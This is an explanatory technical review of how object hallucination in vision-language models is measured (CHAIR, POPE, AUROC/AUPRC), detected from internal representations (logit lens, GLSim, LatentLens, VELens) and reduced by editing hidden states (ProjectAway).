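# Detecting and reducing object hallucination in vision-language models from their internal representations

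## Object hallucination and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Object hallucination occurs when that reply mentions an object that is not in the image. Captioning systems made this mistake before VLMs existed. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph that Neural Baby Talk, a leading system of the time, captioned "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The photograph shows the woman and the phone but no bench. A second system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which is correct, but two of three standard caption metrics gave it the lower score (0.54 against 0.87 on CIDEr, for instance). Those metrics compare a caption's wording with captions that people wrote for the same image,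 so a plausible extra object lowers the score only slightly.

The usual explanation for the bench is that the words written so far suggest it. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning errors with the predictions of a language model that had no access to the image. The systems that hallucinated more made errors closer to those predictions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that four early VLMs also tended to hallucinate expected objects. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most frequent object types in the photo collection. In images with a dining table, 56 to 66% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten types that most often appear alongside dining tables.

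This is a reason to examine the model's internal representations. If the preceding text produced the word, the model's representation of the image may contain little trace of the object, and a detector that reads this representation could detect the mismatch. However, in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that such a detector may rely on the same signals that led to the error.

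### From image to word

Recent VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors. The connector, usually a small network, maps these to vectors of the size that the language model accepts. The language model processes the resulting vectors, called image tokens, together with the words of the prompt. There is often one image token per patch of the image. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) describes this design for two widely studied open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

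The differences between the two models affect how their image tokens can be interpreted. LLaVA-1.5 preserves the layout of the patches, so each image token corresponds to a known place in the image. InstructBLIP's connector takes the user's prompt into account, so the same image can produce different tokens under different prompts.

The language model's input is a sequence of tokens made up of any system text, the image tokens, the prompt and whatever the model has written so far, in that order. Each text token is a word or a piece of a word. The sequence passes through $L$ layers. The vector that represents token $i$ after layer $l$ is its hidden state, $h_i^{(l)}$.

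Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, write the weight that token $t$ places on token $j$ as

$$\alpha_{tj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_t^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m_{tj}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ (the query) and $k_j$ (the key) are vectors of length $d_k$ that the layer computes from the hidden states. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The mask $m_{tj}$ is 0 for tokens up to position $t$ and minus infinity for later ones, so no token receives information from the tokens after it. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel with different queries and keys.

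Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so more attention to earlier text leaves less for the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens come before the prompt, so their hidden states are already final when the model writes its first word.

To choose that word, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary entry. With $x$ for the image and prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the words already written, the probability of each candidate $w$ is

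$$p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U h_{\text{last}}^{(L)}\right)_w$$

The model picks a word from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The logit lens applies the same matrix too early, so to speak. Jiang and colleagues credit it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who proposed it in 2020 for language models without images. It takes a hidden state from any layer and reads it as a distribution over words:

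$$p_i^{(l)}(w) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U h_i^{(l)}\right)_w$$

Decoding image tokens often gives readable text, even though training doesn't directly push a token towards the name of the object in its patch. Wang and colleagues found that image tokens over a suitcase decoded to "suit" and "lug", the first pieces of "suitcase" and "luggage". An object's internal confidence is the highest probability this decoding gives its name across all image tokens and layers. Many names span several pieces. Jiang and colleagues score these names by the highest value among the pieces, while Chen and colleagues score only the first piece.

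### Scores that need only the output

An internal detector uses hidden states or attention weights. The natural comparison is an output-only detector, which uses nothing but the probabilities the model gives to its output words. Two scores are standard. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the object word $y_t$ is

$$s_{\text{NLL}} = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the entropy of the whole next-word distribution is

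$$s_{\text{Ent}} = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A word is more suspect when its negative log-likelihood (NLL) or entropy is higher. Suppose the model gives "bench" 40%, "chair" 30% and "sofa" 30%, and writes "bench". With natural logarithms, the NLL is 0.92 and the entropy is 1.09. If the model had given "bench" 98%, the NLL would be 0.02 and the entropy would also be low.

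Both scores mix uncertainty about the object with uncertainty about the wording. A model split evenly between "sofa" and "couch" gets 0.69 on both, even if the sofa is plainly visible. A strong language prior can also make an absent object highly probable, and then both scores are low when they should be high.

### CHAIR and coverage

To test any detector or remedy, researchers first need to know which mentions are wrong. Most use CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in two versions:

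$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

If four captions mention 20 objects in total, and three of those mentions are hallucinations, two in one caption and one in another, then CHAIR_I is 3/20, or 15%, and CHAIR_S is 2/4, or 50%. The caption with the bench has a CHAIR_I of 33%, because one of the three objects it mentions (a person, a phone and a bench) is hallucinated.

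The counting works by string matching. The original version covers the 80 object types that annotators outlined in COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. A program splits the model's caption into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as a single term so that it doesn't count a dog. An object counts as present if it appears either in the outlines or in the captions that people wrote for the image. Both sources are necessary because the outlines label a "dining table" but not a coffee table, and people writing captions leave out much of what they see. Rohrbach and colleagues found that dropping either source inflated the measured hallucination rate.

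String matching ignores context, which leads to several errors that Chen and colleagues list. The colour orange counts as a fruit. A remark that an empty park would be a good place for people to enjoy the sun counts as a hallucination of people, and a mention of a cat printed on a shirt counts as a cat in the scene. A caption that describes two people where there is one is not penalised. To measure the effect of such errors, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, discard matched words that did not refer to objects in the scene. It discarded 10 to 15% of the matches for three of their newer VLMs, but the relative performance of the detectors under study hardly changed.

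A larger problem is that CHAIR depends on the prompt, so values from different experiments are hard to compare. LLaVA's CHAIR_I rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when Li and colleagues asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", and the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words. Results for InstructBLIP vary even more between papers. Li and colleagues reported 2.6% for captions of about eight words, Jiang and colleagues reported 15.0%, and Chen and colleagues, who asked for a detailed description, reported 26.2%. Their images and counting rules differ somewhat, but caption length probably accounts for much of the spread.

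It also means that a method can lower CHAIR by making the model mention fewer objects. Suppose the four images above contain 25 annotated objects, of which the captions correctly mention 17. An intervention cuts the captions to 10 mentions, one of them hallucinated. CHAIR_I improves from 15% to 10%, but the captions now include only 9 of the 25 objects. Some papers therefore also report recall, the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside CHAIR. AMBER, a 2023 benchmark with its own annotated images, calls it coverage and reports it with a CHAIR score for the same captions.

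The right balance between correctness and coverage depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people who used automatic captions, where some preferred correctness and others preferred coverage.

### POPE's yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to get away from parsing captions. It asks the model "Is there a chair in the image?" and checks the answer. They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three sampling rules:

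- random: any object type missing from the image
- popular: the types most frequent in the whole collection
- adversarial: the types that most often occur together with what the image does contain, such as skis for a snowboarding scene

Each rule produces 3,000 questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". InstructBLIP answered 88.7% correctly on the random set and 74.4% on the adversarial set, as one would expect if co-occurrence drives hallucination.

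The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything still gets an F1 of 66.7%, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. Several early VLMs answered "yes" to almost everything. On the adversarial set, LLaVA did so 99.1% of the time and scored 67.0%.

This weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE, that it is more stable than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 varied little across four wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points against 3.2 for CHAIR_I. But all four F1 scores lie between 66.7 and 68.7, close to the score for always answering "yes", where there is little room to vary. Their check against captions is more convincing. None of the 1,303 objects to which InstructBLIP answered "no" appeared in its captions, and for MiniGPT-4,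 5 of 1,445 did.

Evaluators can also choose what counts as an answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes several ways of extracting the "yes" or "no". An evaluator can search the generated text for either word, which ignores the exact vocabulary entry the model chose. An evaluator who compares probabilities instead has to decide which entries count as "yes", since a vocabulary may hold several variants with different capitalization or spacing. As a result, two papers can report POPE scores on the same questions but measure slightly different things.

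### Scoring a detector

CHAIR and POPE evaluate the VLM, so a detector needs a different kind of metric. A detector gives every object mention a score, and the user flags mentions that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. To avoid choosing one threshold, researchers report metrics that summarize performance across all thresholds.

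AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated mention scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Its chance level is 50%. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the precision of the flags averaged over all levels of recall. Its chance level is the share of hallucinated mentions in the data.

If a detector ranks the three hallucinations among the 20 mentions in the earlier example first, third and sixth, it correctly orders 47 of the 51 pairs of a hallucinated and a real mention, so its AUROC is 92%. Precision at those three ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which averages to an AUPRC of 72%, against a chance level of 15%. The three false alarms lower AUROC by only 8 points from a perfect score, but they lower AUPRC by 28. When hallucinations are a minority, AUPRC is closer to what a user of the detector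 would experience. However, AUPRC values are not directly comparable between models with different hallucination rates, because the chance level changes with the rate.

### Hallucination rates in open models

That chance level also measures how often each model hallucinates. Chen and colleagues asked VLMs released between 2023 and 2026 to describe 5,000 COCO images in detail, and repeated the test for six of the models on 5,000 images from Objects365, a collection with labels for 365 object types. They counted only the first mention of each object and left out the word "orange", so their hallucination rates are close but not identical to CHAIR_I.

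| Model | Hallucinated mentions, COCO | Hallucinated mentions, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 34.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 39.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 36.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 20.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.3% | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.0% | not tested |

On COCO, hallucination rates are generally lower for newer models, falling from about 25% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 21% for Qwen3VL-8B and 15% for Gemma-4-E4B, though Qwen3.5-9B does no better than its predecessor. Objects365 shows no such improvement, and two of the newest models tested on it have the highest rates.

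Both columns may overstate the hallucination rate. Objects365 has no human-written captions to supplement its labels, and results on COCO suggest that this alone inflates the count. The words that Claude discarded may also have inflated the rates. In the extreme case, where a tenth of Qwen3VL-8B's matched words did not refer to objects and all of them had counted as hallucinations, its true rate on COCO would still be about 12%, compared with the measured 21%.

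All of these are open models, chosen because reading or editing hidden states and attention weights requires the model's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial systems do not release. An output-only detector can work with any service that returns word probabilities. Chen and colleagues also kept to small open models to limit computing costs, and they caution that frontier models may hallucinate at different rates.

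## Reading objects off the image tokens

Jiang and colleagues use the model's internal confidence to detect hallucinations. If a caption mentions a truck but no image token decodes to "truck" at any layer, the mention is suspect. The detector needs no training because it uses only the model's existing unembedding matrix.

### Internal confidence

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the calculation has four steps:

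1. Run the image through the model and keep the hidden state of every image token after every layer. The image becomes a 24 × 24 grid of tokens and the language model has 32 layers, so there are 576 × 32 = 18,432 hidden states.
2. Apply the logit lens, including the softmax, to each one. This gives 18,432 probability distributions over the vocabulary.
3. Look up the object's name, or its highest-scoring piece, in each distribution.
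4. Keep the largest of the 18,432 values.

With $n$ image tokens and $L$ layers, the internal confidence of object $o$ is

$$c_o = \max_{1 \le l \le L}\ \max_{1 \le i \le n}\ p_i^{(l)}(o)$$

In one example, LLaVA described a street corner with a stop sign, a parked car and a truck further back. The internal confidence was 99.27% for "stop sign" and 2.34% for "truck". Jiang and colleagues used a 10% threshold for LLaVA when they later erased objects. That threshold keeps the stop sign and flags the truck. The word "truck" doesn't always score low, and in a second street scene it got 90.28%.

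The right threshold depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues used 20% for InstructBLIP and higher thresholds for two newer VLMs, Cambrian-1 (30%) and LLaVA-NeXT (40%). An internal confidence of 25% would therefore count as evidence that an object is present when using InstructBLIP, but not when using the other two, where it would count as evidence against.

Keeping each token's score instead of taking the maximum gives a map of where in the image the object's name is readable. Jiang and colleagues tested such maps for LLaVA against outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs. After thresholding, the maps labelled 76.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 67.3% for maps made from the model's attention weights. This suggests that high scores usually come from the object's own patches rather than from the general character of the scene.

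### Results on captions

As a first check, Jiang and colleagues computed the internal confidence for all 80 COCO object types in 5,000 images. Types present in the image scored higher than absent ones. This test is easy because most absent types are things no caption would mention, like a giraffe in a kitchen. Detecting hallucinations is harder because the model has just mentioned every object being tested.

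For the harder test, they captioned 5,000 COCO images with InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 and scored the real and hallucinated objects in the captions. The baseline was an output-only score, the probability the model gave each object word as it wrote it. They repeated the test on 500 images with LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1.

| Model | Images | AUROC, output probability | AUROC, internal confidence | mAP, output probability | mAP, internal confidence |
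|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 500 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 500 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The paper's headline result is a relative improvement in mAP (mean average precision, here essentially AUPRC) of 47% for InstructBLIP and 22% for LLaVA. In absolute terms, InstructBLIP's mAP rose by 0.25 from a baseline of 0.53, and LLaVA's rose by 0.11 from a baseline of 0.49.

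The mAP values also need care because Jiang and colleagues treated real objects as the positives, which makes the chance level equal to the share of real objects. In a comparable set of LLaVA captions, they counted 15,053 real objects and 4,372 hallucinated ones. That ratio would put chance at 0.77, well above the 0.60 that internal confidence achieved, yet its AUROC of 0.68 is clearly better than chance. The most likely explanation is that the test set held roughly equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects.

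For the newer models, the high mAP values mostly reflect how rarely these models hallucinate. About 7% of LLaVA-NeXT's mentions were hallucinations, so a random score would get an mAP of about 0.93. For Cambrian-1, about 3% were, so a random score would get about 0.97, the same as internal confidence. AUROC is more informative here, but for Cambrian-1 it is based on very few errors, because only 46 of its 500 captions (9.2%) contained a hallucination.

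*GLSIM* (Park and Li, 2025) independently measured the AUROC of internal confidence on its own sample of COCO images and largely replicated the original results. The scores were 81.9% for InstructBLIP, 72.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77.8% for LLaVA-NeXT, all within five points of the original figures. Cambrian-1 reached only 65.4%, so its original score of 83% was probably due to the small sample. The baseline, the output probability of the object word, was also stronger than in the original study, reaching about 64% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where Jiang and colleagues had measured 47%.

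### Where a single maximum fails

Names made of several pieces cause the first problem. The score uses the highest-scoring piece, and "hot dog" contains "dog", so a real dog in the photograph can raise the internal confidence for a hallucinated hot dog. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that pieces shared between words add noise. Park and Li's detector avoids this case by scoring only the first piece, but it then scores "hot dog" using only the word "hot".

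Generic words are a bigger problem. Jiang and colleagues took nearly 56,000 patches from inside COCO's object outlines and checked whether the logit lens's top three predictions included the correct object type. They did for 92.0% of toilet patches and 85.7% of stop sign patches, but for only 9.4% of cup patches and 0.5% of person patches. Jiang and colleagues explain that patches showing people decode to more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl", whereas a banana is usually just "banana". People made up a fifth of the patches, so this failure is common, and a low internal confidence for "person" is weak evidence that nobody is in the picture.

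The score can also be too high, because it is a maximum over 18,432 values and one spurious match is enough to raise it. Park and Li show hallucinated objects that got high internal confidence from an unrelated part of the image. Parts of the image that resemble the hallucinated object have a similar effect on any detector that relies on local evidence. In one of Park and Li's examples, a model hallucinated a handbag in a photograph of a motorcycle, and the supposed handbag matched the leather seat.

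Internal confidence uses only the object's name from the caption, so "next to the keyboard is a mouse" and "in the grass is a mouse" get the same score for the same image. The hidden state of the word "mouse" in the caption also depends on the words before it, so it could help distinguish the two captions.

### Comparing hidden states directly

One remedy is to compare the object word's hidden state directly with those of the image tokens, without using the vocabulary. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

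Contextual Lens, which Phukan and colleagues proposed in 2025, works this way. The original method averages the hidden states of a whole generated description and finds the image token most similar to that average. Park and Li adapted it to single objects. With $h_o^{(l')}$ for the hidden state of the object word in the caption at layer $l'$, the adapted score is

$$s_{\text{CL}}(o) = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \cos\left(h_o^{(l')}, h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

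A patch that decodes to "skier" can now support the word "person" if their hidden states are similar, and the score depends on how the caption uses the word. But the score is still based on only the single best patch.

Park and Li's own method, GLSim, uses several patches and adds a comparison with the scene as a whole. It first applies the logit lens to the image tokens at one layer and selects the $K$ tokens that give the object's name the highest probability. Call this set $I(o)$. The local score is the average similarity between the object word and these tokens:

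$$s_{\text{local}}(o) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in I(o)} \cos\left(h_i^{(l)}, h_o^{(l')}\right)$$

The logit lens therefore selects the $K$ patches, and cosine similarity measures how well they match the word. If an object is absent, the selected patches will usually show something else and have a low similarity to the word.

The global score compares the object word with the last token of the prompt. Attention has passed information from the image and the instructions to this token, so Park and Li treat it as a summary of both:

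$$s_{\text{global}}(o) = \cos\left(h_{\text{prompt}}^{(l)}, h_o^{(l')}\right)$$

GLSim is a weighted average of the two:

$$s_{\text{GLSim}}(o) = w\, s_{\text{global}}(o) + (1-w)\, s_{\text{local}}(o)$$

Suppose $K = 4$ and $w = 0.6$, and a model describes a birthday party with a cake. The four selected patches have similarities of 0.40, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 to the word "cake", so the local score is their average, 0.35. If the global score is 0.30, GLSim gives 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.32. The model also mentions a dining table that isn't there. A table suits a party as well as a cake does, so its global score is also 0.30, but its local score is only 0.10 and its total is 0.22. The handbag on the motorcycle might have a local score of 0.35 because of the seat, but a global score of 0.10, for a total of 0.20. A threshold of 0.25 classifies all three objects correctly. Neither score could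 do this alone, because the cake ties with the table on the global score and with the handbag on the local one.

Park and Li tested the components separately on COCO with LLaVA-1.5-7B and with Shikra, a VLM whose training emphasised image regions. The values are AUROC in percent.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 72.9 | 69.1 |
| Contextual Lens | 75.4 | 69.5 |
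| Local score, best patch only | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| Local score, top K patches | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Global score | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| GLSim, best patch only | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| GLSim, top K patches | 83.7 | 83.0 |

For LLaVA, using similarity to the best patch instead of its probability added about 4 points, averaging over more patches added another 2, and the global score added 5. The best $K$ was 32 for LLaVA, about 6% of its image tokens, and 16 for Shikra. With a smaller $K$, the average left out parts of the object, and with a larger one it included background. The best $w$ was around 0.6.

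The logit lens was the best way to choose the patches, even though its probabilities made a mediocre detector. On LLaVA, the local score reached 78.8% when the logit lens chose the patches, 76.2% with cosine similarity and 66.3% with the patches that received the most attention. With attention-chosen patches, GLSim scored 79.4%, practically the same as the global score alone, so the local score added almost nothing. When an object's name was split into several tokens, the choice between using the first token, the last token or the average of all of them changed GLSim's AUROC by less than one point.

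The global score is harder to interpret. Replacing the last prompt token with the average of all image tokens lowered its AUROC from 79.3% to 71.3%, and using the last image token lowered it to 65.9%. So the strongest single component in the table doesn't compare the word with the image tokens. It may measure how well the object fits the scene, as Park and Li argue. A word's hidden state could also reflect how far into the caption the word occurs, which could separate real from hallucinated objects without any check against the image.

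GLSim fits no weights, but it needs labelled examples, because Park and Li chose $K$, $w$ and the two layers for each model on a validation set. Performance also falls outside COCO. On Objects365 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, GLSim reached 72.6%, internal confidence 68.7% and Contextual Lens 63.2%. On COCO, Contextual Lens scored higher than internal confidence.

GLSim is also less useful in practice than its AUROC of 84% suggests. At the threshold Park and Li chose, which gave the best F1 score for real objects, it classified 81.8% of LLaVA's object mentions correctly. Calling every mention real would have been right 78.3% of the time. Their precision and recall imply that this threshold catches only about three in ten hallucinations, and that a little over a quarter of its flags are false alarms. A stricter threshold would catch more hallucinations but also flag more real objects. Asking LLaVA a yes-or-no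 question about each object it had mentioned was slightly less accurate, at 79.5%, and took 8.1 seconds per image instead of 1.6.

### When image tokens can be read as words

All of these methods except Contextual Lens assume that the logit lens gives meaningful output for image tokens. This assumption holds better for some models than for others. Park and Li report an AUROC of 81.9% for internal confidence on InstructBLIP, but only 60.3% on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 63.3% on InternVL3-8B. GLSim did better on the last two models, with 76.1% and 73.2%, but still well below its results on LLaVA-1.5.

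How well objects can be read off the image tokens also depends on the layer. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B decode to the names of the image's objects at about the rate of random guessing until the middle layers, after which the rate rises. Internal confidence is a maximum over all layers, so it includes many where little is readable and a high value is more likely to be a fluke.

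In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured readability across 15 VLMs. They built nine by connecting each of three language models to each of three vision encoders and training only the connector. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each sampled patch, they gave GPT-5 the image and the logit lens's five highest-ranked words, and asked whether any word was relevant. The test was lenient because a word could pass by naming something elsewhere in the image or a related concept. GPT-5's verdicts agreed well with human ones on 1,020 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

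Averaged over models and layers, the logit lens gave a relevant word for only 24% of image tokens. In the nine purpose-built models, the rate was below 25% at early layers. At late layers it reached 60 to 80% in the models based on OLMo, an open language model, but it stayed low at every layer in three of the others.

A token can hold information even when the readout fails. Krojer and colleagues propose an alternative, LatentLens, which compares image tokens with the hidden states of words in real sentences. They ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored hidden states from eight layers. To interpret an image token, they find the stored states most similar to it and look up the words and sentences they came from. A patch showing a clock tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". By the same GPT-5 test, 68% of image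 tokens were readable this way.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that the unembedding matrix wasn't trained to decode image tokens at early layers. It normally receives only final-layer hidden states, while image tokens entering the language model resemble the hidden states that words have at its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16.

Another of their examples is more worrying for hallucination detection. In an image of printed text, LatentLens decoded one token to "couch", which was the word on the page. The logit lens decoded the same token to "potato", the next word in the phrase "couch potato". The unembedding matrix predicts the next word, so it can produce the name of something that is only associated with what the patch shows. If this also happens with ordinary photographs, the associations that cause hallucinations could also distort the readout.

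LatentLens might make a better detector, but Krojer and colleagues didn't test it as one, or study whether its descriptions predict what the model writes. It also had less success with some larger models, with only 33 to 35% of image tokens readable in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, change the model to suit the readout. They found that logit-lens maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B often covered the queried object only partly. Since ordinary training doesn't directly reward readable image tokens, they add a second training objective. For an object name $v$, let $P$ be the set of all image tokens and $P'$ the tokens inside the box that annotators drew around the object. The extra loss is

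$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}} = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{i \in P'} \log p_i^{(L)}(v) \; - \; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{i \in P \setminus P'} \log\left(1 - p_i^{(L)}(v)\right)$$

The first term raises the probability of "cat" on the patches inside the cat's box, and the second lowers it everywhere else. Training minimises the usual text-prediction loss plus half of this two-term loss. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report sharper maps for both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as well as better hallucination scores, with no drop in general question-answering performance.

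Their explanation for the poor maps, that attention mixes text into the image tokens and dilutes their content, is less convincing. In both models the image comes before the question, so the question's words cannot alter the image tokens. The lack of any direct training signal is enough to explain the poor maps. The method also needs annotated boxes and fine-tuning, so it can't be used to check an existing model as it is.

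### Ranks, and evidence that the answer ignores

A less invasive option is to replace the probabilities with ranks. A word's softmax probability depends on every word in the vocabulary. If a patch shows a skier, a high probability for "skier" lowers the probability of "person", even if "person" still ranks far above "dog" or "car". *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) introduces VELens, a probe that uses only the ranking. For each image token and layer, it computes the share of competing words that rank below the target word. If "red" outranks six of the seven other colours, the score is 6/7, or 0.86. VELens combines the scores of the tokens in the object's region into one value per layer, and a logistic regression trained on labelled examples uses these values to make the final classification.

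VELens was tested on about 6,000 photographs with annotated objects and attributes. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, it recognised an object's correct colour with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.79 for internal confidence, and its shape with 0.91 against 0.64. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the results were 0.94 against 0.78 for colour and 0.87 against 0.67 for shape. In a separate test of whether a region contained a named object, VELens reached 0.90 on LLaVA and internal confidence reached 0.53.

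The improvement may not come only from using ranks. VELens also keeps the layers separate, whereas internal confidence reduces them to one number, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Keeping the layers separate probably matters, because Veikherman and colleagues found no single layer that worked best throughout. In Qwen2.5-VL, materials were readable from early layers, while colours and objects became readable only near the end. The object test also differs from hallucination detection because it compares the inside of an annotated box with the outside, and a detector for captions has no such box.

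They mainly used VELens to find out why models give wrong answers to questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" In 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the probes found evidence of both the object and its correct attribute in the model's hidden states, so the model had the information but failed to use it.

Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each image and ran the probes again. Let $M = 1$ mean that the probes find the evidence in the original image and $M_- = 1$ that they find it in the noisy one. The share $\mu$ of errors in which the evidence was really there then satisfies

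$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(M = 0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M_- = 0 \mid \text{error})}$$

For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 is roughly 0.775. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. The calculation assumes that the probes find no evidence at least as often when it is truly missing as when it is only noisy. If they often detect evidence that isn't there, the assumption fails and the bound is too high.

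These errors are about objects that are in the image. When an object is hallucinated, the evidence for the correct answer is that its name is hard to find among the image tokens. A small experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, described in a single forum post from July 2026, examined this case using the Jacobian lens, a method Anthropic developed for language models. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to a hidden state. The Jacobian lens instead estimates which words would become more likely if that hidden state changed slightly, averaged over many inputs.

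In the experiment, LLaVA answered "yes" to "Is there a lamp in this image?" for all 39 images without a lamp and all 39 images with one, which fits the bias towards "yes" that Li and colleagues found with POPE. At the image tokens of the images without a lamp, however, the names of objects that were present had a median rank of 16 out of 32,000 vocabulary entries, while "lamp" had a median rank of 111. When the question became a choice between a lamp and an object that was in the image, LLaVA chose correctly in at least 75 of 78 trials. The information needed to answer correctly was therefore available, but the form of the question determined whether it affected the answer.

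The ordinary logit lens separated present from absent objects as clearly as the Jacobian lens did. The input order mattered because the question came before the image, the reverse of LLaVA's usual order, so the image tokens could receive information from the word "lamp". Absent objects that the question didn't mention had a median rank of 430, so naming an absent object made it easier to read from the image tokens. With only 39 images, 13 object categories and one model, the experiment is suggestive at best.

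## Erasing an object from the image tokens

If the name of a hallucinated object leaves only a weak trace in the image tokens, removing that trace may stop the model from mentioning the object. Jiang and colleagues based their editing method, ProjectAway, on this idea. It changes the hidden states of the image tokens at one layer, but not the model's weights or the prompt. The model then writes a new caption from the changed states.

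### The edit, step by step

ProjectAway first computes a text vector $t$ to represent the object. It passes the object's name through the language model on its own and takes the hidden state of the name's last token at a chosen layer, $l^T$. For "hot dog", the last token is "dog", but attention has already passed information from "hot" to it, so the vector reflects the whole name.

The edit itself takes place at a second chosen layer, $l^I$. For the hidden state $k$ of each image token at that layer, the algorithm does the following:

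1. Compute the dot product $p = k \cdot t$, which is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction.
2. If $p$ is zero or negative, leave $k$ as it is.
3. If $p$ is positive, replace $k$ with

$$k' = k - \alpha \, \frac{p}{\lVert t \rVert^2} \, t$$

The fraction $p / \lVert t \rVert^2$ is the number of copies of $t$ in $k$, and $\alpha$ sets what multiple of that number to subtract. The subtraction scales the part of $k$ along $t$ by $1 - \alpha$ and leaves the part perpendicular to $t$ unchanged.

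Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with $t = (2, 0)$ for "bench" and an image token $k = (3, 4)$. Then $p = 6$ and $\lVert t \rVert^2 = 4$, so $k$ contains 1.5 copies of $t$. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit gives $(3, 4) - 1.5 \times (2, 0) = (0, 4)$, which removes the part along "bench". With $\alpha = 3.5$, it gives $(3, 4) - 5.25 \times (2, 0) = (-7.5, 4)$. The part along "bench" is now −2.5 times its original value, and the vector's length has grown from 5 to 8.5.

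Jiang and colleagues used a weight of 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.5 for InstructBLIP. Both weights are large enough to turn image tokens that matched the object's name away from it, rather than only erasing the match. The tokens that matched best then point away most strongly. Tokens whose dot product with the name was already negative don't change. In the edited LLaVA, a patch that resembled a bench can therefore match "bench" less well than a patch of empty grass does.

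To remove several objects, ProjectAway repeats the edit for each name. Names with similar text vectors can interfere with each other. If the vectors for "truck" and "car" overlap, erasing a hallucinated truck also removes some of the evidence for a real car.

The detector and the edit use different vectors. Internal confidence depends on the unembedding matrix, while ProjectAway subtracts a hidden state of the word, $t$. Evidence for an object can therefore remain after the edit if that evidence lies in directions other than $t$.

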